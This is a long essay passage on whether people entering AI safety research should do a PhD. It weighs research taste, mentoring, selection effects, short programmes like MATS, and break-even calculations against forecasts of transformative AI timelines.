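Gleave concedes that a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. A student who spends three years on attacks that fool image classifiers may learn to predict which attacks will work and which papers reviewers will accept. She could still have no idea whether her work would make a powerful system less dangerous, because nobody around her needed to consider the question.

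He suggests that students learn this elsewhere, by attending safety workshops, interning with a safety team or starting a reading group. In one format he likes, a member studies another researcher's agenda in depth and defends it to the group, and everyone then argues about it, which is less personal than criticising someone in the room. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* also recommends setting aside at least a day to draft one's own agenda, and then continuing to revise it.

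This concession weakens his case more than he acknowledges. Choosing which ideas to pursue distinguishes a research lead, and in alignment that choice depends on whether an idea would reduce the danger as well as whether it would work. A PhD in a department with no interest in alignment teaches students to judge only whether an idea would work. In a group like Hadfield-Menell's at MIT, a student can practise both kinds of judgement.

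### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who started a German PhD in technical AI safety and left it. It recommends Gleave for the opposing view, but the two writers agree that a PhD can develop research taste, the ability to generate and judge ideas, and both warn students about bad supervisors.

Gleave and the former student disagree about how quickly students get feedback. The former student recalls projects that lasted months or years, perhaps one meeting a week with a supervisor who might not know the subject well, and a long wait to find out whether anyone would publish or use the work. Gleave also assumes roughly weekly conversations, but he counts the mentor's reaction as feedback, while the former student wants to know what happened to the research. A weekly meeting with an expert on the student's problem could be very valuable,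 but she would learn much less from someone who mainly asks whether the paper is ready.

The former student mainly complains that academics are too far from the decisions that matter. Most papers have no effect on how anyone builds AI. Company employees hear about safety problems as they arise and can put solutions into use themselves, whereas an academic may invent a problem, persuade herself that it's important and spend years on it. The former student accepts that more basic research is different, because it is meant to supply parts of later breakthroughs. Someone who wants to improve the safeguards on next year's chatbot therefore has a good reason to join a company, but someone studying a problem that no company has yet faced loses less by staying at a university.

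The former student also regularly dropped ideas for experiments for lack of computing power, but called this only a medium-sized problem for academics in general.

A LessWrong commenter on Gleave's post *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* raised a different worry, that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, make students possessive about ideas and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD under an advisor who doesn't do clear and honest work.

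A respondent, probably Gleave, agreed that some groups ignore fraud or put publishing above everything else, and urged applicants to ask an advisor's current students hard questions before accepting an offer. But the respondent disputed the conclusion, arguing that even with a mediocre advisor, a student learns to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment with different random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. The respondent often found these basics missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced mentor.

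Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology, thought academia was no worse than other professions in this respect, but doubted how much students practise the skills Gleave values. The commenter estimated that students usually spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. At 40 hours a week, that would be under 90 hours over five years. The figure is a guess from a different field, and it probably excludes the informal judgements a student makes whenever an experiment fails. But a student whose advisor assigns every project could well get that little practice.

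A PhD can also affect the student's mental health. The former student was unhappy and unproductive, had seen the same in others, and blamed long projects, isolation and the randomness of peer review. One of Gleave's readers would have considered a PhD for its impact, but cared more about not becoming depressed. Gleave accepts that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but he thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research rather than from universities, and that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may be just as badly off. If he is right, someone prone to depression gains little by leaving a PhD to do the same kind of research alone. A more structured job would be easier on them, but would probably teach them less about leading research.

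The former student also gives a less familiar argument for doing the degree. A safety organisation that turns one applicant down will hire someone else who cares about safety, but a student who takes a PhD place that would have gone to someone with no interest in the subject adds to the number of safety researchers. The argument is strongest for ordinary machine-learning groups, because the next applicant to a group known for alignment probably cares about it too. So a student often adds most to the number of alignment researchers by joining a group that can give her little help with alignment.

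### Does a PhD produce good researchers or select them?

Most research leads at AI companies have PhDs, according to Gleave. That could be true even if the degree had taught them nothing, because the best programmes admit people who already have publications and enthusiastic references. Similarly, according to the reply to the comment about integrity, most students with poor advisors turned out to be fine researchers, but admissions may explain much of their success.

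The former student points out that the people who lead interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. These well-known exceptions show that a PhD isn't necessary, but they are little guide to an average applicant's chances without one. A commenter who joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree and got regular mentoring there warned others not to generalise from such an unusual case.

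It is hard to separate the effect of a PhD's training from the effect of selection. Suppose 20% of graduates from top programmes become research leads, compared with 10% of similar people who took research jobs. The degree may have doubled the graduates' chances, or admissions committees may have picked people who were already twice as likely to succeed. Researchers could find out by recruiting people who are undecided between a PhD and a job and assigning them to one or the other at random. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, they would need about 200 people in each group, whereas CHAI has produced 18 former doctoral students in ten years. They would also have to wait most of a decade for the result.

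A cheaper study would compare applicants whom a university barely admitted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should have similar ability, so a large difference in their later research would suggest that the training worked. Universities have the necessary records, but a single department rejects few people who go on to work on alignment, so several would have to combine their data.

The claim about baselines and repeated runs is easier to test. Someone could collect safety papers, hide the names and count how many report repeated runs, then check which first authors had doctoral training. Even a large difference wouldn't justify a five-year degree, because a good supervisor can teach those habits in weeks. The case for spending years on a PhD depends on whether it develops research taste, and the evidence for that is mostly testimony from people who did one.

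The goal misgeneralisation study is some evidence for the value of mentoring, though not of a PhD. Beginners seem to have found its main result without an academic's help, and David Krueger then improved the paper within a single project.

### Short programmes

Readers in the same comment thread disagreed about whether short programmes have solved the shortage of mentors. One thought Gleave was plainly wrong that mentors' time is scarce, arguing that MATS was adding good mentors every six months and that many researchers seemed eager to give a newcomer 30 minutes a week. Another replied that these arrangements are temporary, while students probably need years to develop good taste.

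A short programme may offer more contact with a supervisor per week than a PhD. The MATS placement with Jacob Steinhardt's organisation promised over two hours of individual meetings a week, which would come to about 24 hours in three months. A doctoral student who sees her advisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 225 hours in five years. She also has time to try an idea of her own, see it fail and try again, which hardly anyone can do in three months. But three months is long enough to learn how a good researcher works and to find out whether one enjoys research.

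No published study appears to compare the later research of people who did PhDs with that of people who did short programmes, and the comparison would be difficult because many did both. The review of nine short programmes recorded where participants went next, but not how good their research was. MATS can now choose its participants almost as selectively as Harvard does, so even if they went on to do excellent research, much of that would be due to whom it admitted, as it is for doctoral programmes.

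In late 2024, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* addressed people who had just finished MATS or ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills for alignment research. It urged those without firm plans to apply for PhDs, since applying takes fairly little effort and a student can leave if something better comes up. Since 2017, CHAI's interns had similarly used a few months' research to get into doctoral programmes.

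A first job can serve the same purpose. Gleave thinks a year or two as an engineer is often a good start for a future research lead, as long as the job lets them publish and earn a strong recommendation letter. Junior doctoral students often begin by helping senior ones, and someone who arrives with more experience may be able to skip that stage. Although a doctoral stipend feels like a raise after an undergraduate budget, it is a painful cut from a company salary, so Gleave advises future students to live cheaply while they are well paid.

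Starting a PhD is less final than it looks, because students can leave early. A student who leaves after two good years loses much less than one who stays for five out of embarrassment. The former student had decided in advance to reconsider the PhD after a while, and thinks many more people should quit. Lawrence Chan and probably Collin Burns left Berkeley for safety jobs without finishing.

### How many useful years are left?

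If advanced AI will soon do alignment research better than people can, a PhD may finish too late to be useful. Gleave thinks it takes around five years to become a research lead, so he finds training for that role unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years and much better for someone who expects it in ten.

Suppose human alignment research will remain useful for another $T$ years, and a student would produce one unit a year if she started work now. A five-year PhD that produced nothing useful would leave her $T-5$ years, so it would have to multiply her later output by at least

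$$m = \frac{T}{T-5}.$$

With ten useful years, $m$ is 2. With seven it is 3.5, and with five or fewer no improvement is enough.

Few doctoral students produce nothing. Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, compared a PhD to an entry-level research job, though the first year or two of an American one can look more like school. He was an advisor at 80,000 Hours at the time. If each year of the PhD is worth a fraction $f$ of a year of other work, the requirement becomes

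$$m = \frac{T-5f}{T-5}.$$

At half value, $m$ falls to 2.25 for seven useful years and 1.5 for ten. If a student does alignment research as good as she'd have done in a job, $f$ is 1 and she loses nothing by taking the degree at any $T$ above five. Her thesis topic therefore matters more to this calculation than most differences between forecasts. A shorter degree also lowers $m$, to about 1.4 for a three-year British PhD at half value with seven useful years remaining.

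No one knows whether a PhD can double or triple someone's output. One commenter on Gleave's post thought tripling was plausible, because a few researchers produce far more than the rest, but opposed PhDs that don't contribute directly to alignment.

### When nobody knows the date

Nobody knows $T$, and the calculation can change a lot once a student allows for that. A commenter pointed out that advanced AI arriving "within ten years" is quite different from its arriving in about ten years. If it's equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, half the possible dates fall before the student would graduate. For an uncertain date and a PhD that produces nothing, the required multiple is the average number of useful years divided by the average number left after the degree, or

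$$m = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{\mathbb{E}[\max(T-5,\,0)]}.$$

In this case that comes to 4, twice the figure for a known date ten years away.

But the commenter also described a world with a half-life of ten years, in which the chance of survival halves every decade. The required multiple is then only about 1.4, because there is always a chance of many more useful years, which a graduate can use fully. Two students who both put the median at ten years could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

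Lawsen made a simpler estimate using forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website. In early 2023, forecasters there gave a 9% chance that artificial general intelligence already existed by the question's definition, and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later, after January 2029. Leaving out the first 9%, he calculated that a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made her a bit more than twice as effective. He thought that such forecasts were too unreliable to take literally and that personal fit usually mattered more.

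A reader objected that a year of work now is worth more than a year of work later. The field is growing, so each researcher's share of the effort shrinks, and some work has to be done in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year everything that ten people could do in ten years. The reader suggested that work could be 10–20% more valuable for each year sooner it is done. If a researcher has ten useful years left and produces nothing during the PhD, the PhD would then have to make them 2.6 to 3.5 times as productive afterward to break even, rather than twice as productive.

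Lawsen answered that some considerations favor doing a PhD. Researchers will know more about the systems they have to control as those systems get closer, and research leads may become more useful as the field fills up with beginners who need direction. A PhD also replaces a person's first years of work, when she would have produced the least, rather than five of her most productive years.

### The forecasts of 2026

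A student who applies this December would normally start in autumn 2027 and, in an American programme, finish in 2032. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gave March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, which would be halfway through her first year. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, just after she would graduate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported much later medians for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with excellent forecasting records.

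The table shows what the PhD would have to achieve if useful human research ended on each of these dates, with two other dates for comparison.

| Useful human research ends | Years from autumn 2027 | Multiple needed if the PhD produces nothing | Multiple needed at half value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | 0.5 | none is enough | none is enough |
| October 2032 (Metaculus) | about 5 | none is enough | none is enough |
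| 2034 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 2037 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2047 (Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters) | 20 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | 23 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

None of these dates is a forecast of when human alignment research will stop being useful. OpenAI's is a company's target, and an automated researcher might still need people to decide what it should study. The other dates come from forecasts that define general AI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These differences in definition may explain much of the gap between 2032 and 2050.

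A student who takes the early dates seriously need not reject the PhD. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that useful work will end one year after she'd start and a 40% chance that it will last 20 years. Even if she produces nothing useful during the PhD, each year of work after it needs to be only 1.4 times as useful as a year in a job. This is because she'd lose only one year of work by being at university in the short scenario. The degree looks worst to someone confident that the useful years will end between about 2032 and 2035, when she'd have had five to eight years of work in a job and at most three after a PhD.

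This calculation assumes that every year of work is equally valuable. If the one year in the short scenario were worth ten ordinary years, because researchers could influence the most important systems just before their release, the required multiple would rise to 2.3. To have that influence, she'd also need to be somewhere that could use her help immediately. Someone who already has an offer from a company's safety team has more to lose from a PhD than someone who would spend that year looking for a job.

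### What AI agents can already do

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

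In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. There were only two cases, and companies have since released more capable models, but the results fit Gleave's distinction between carrying out research and judging it.

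Safety research may also be slower to automate than work that makes AI more capable. Jan Wehner, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, mainly because they offer clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. If he is right, people trained to judge safety research will stay useful for longer than the general forecasts imply, but more powerful systems will arrive before much of the safety research is finished.

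If AI agents take over the engineering first, the skills someone learns quickly in an engineering job will lose value sooner than good judgement will. That favours the kind of training Gleave describes. But it also makes the usual start of a PhD less attractive, because Gleave advises students to spend their first year or two learning to carry out other people's projects.

Agents could also reduce the advantage of having a mentor. Gleave's argument assumes that testing an idea takes about six months, so a mentor's guess is much quicker than an experiment. If agents cut the test to three weeks, an independent researcher who could pay for the computing power would go from ten results in five years to more than 80. She'd still need somebody to tell her which of the 80 mattered for safety, and a PhD provides such a person only if her advisor or colleagues work on safety.
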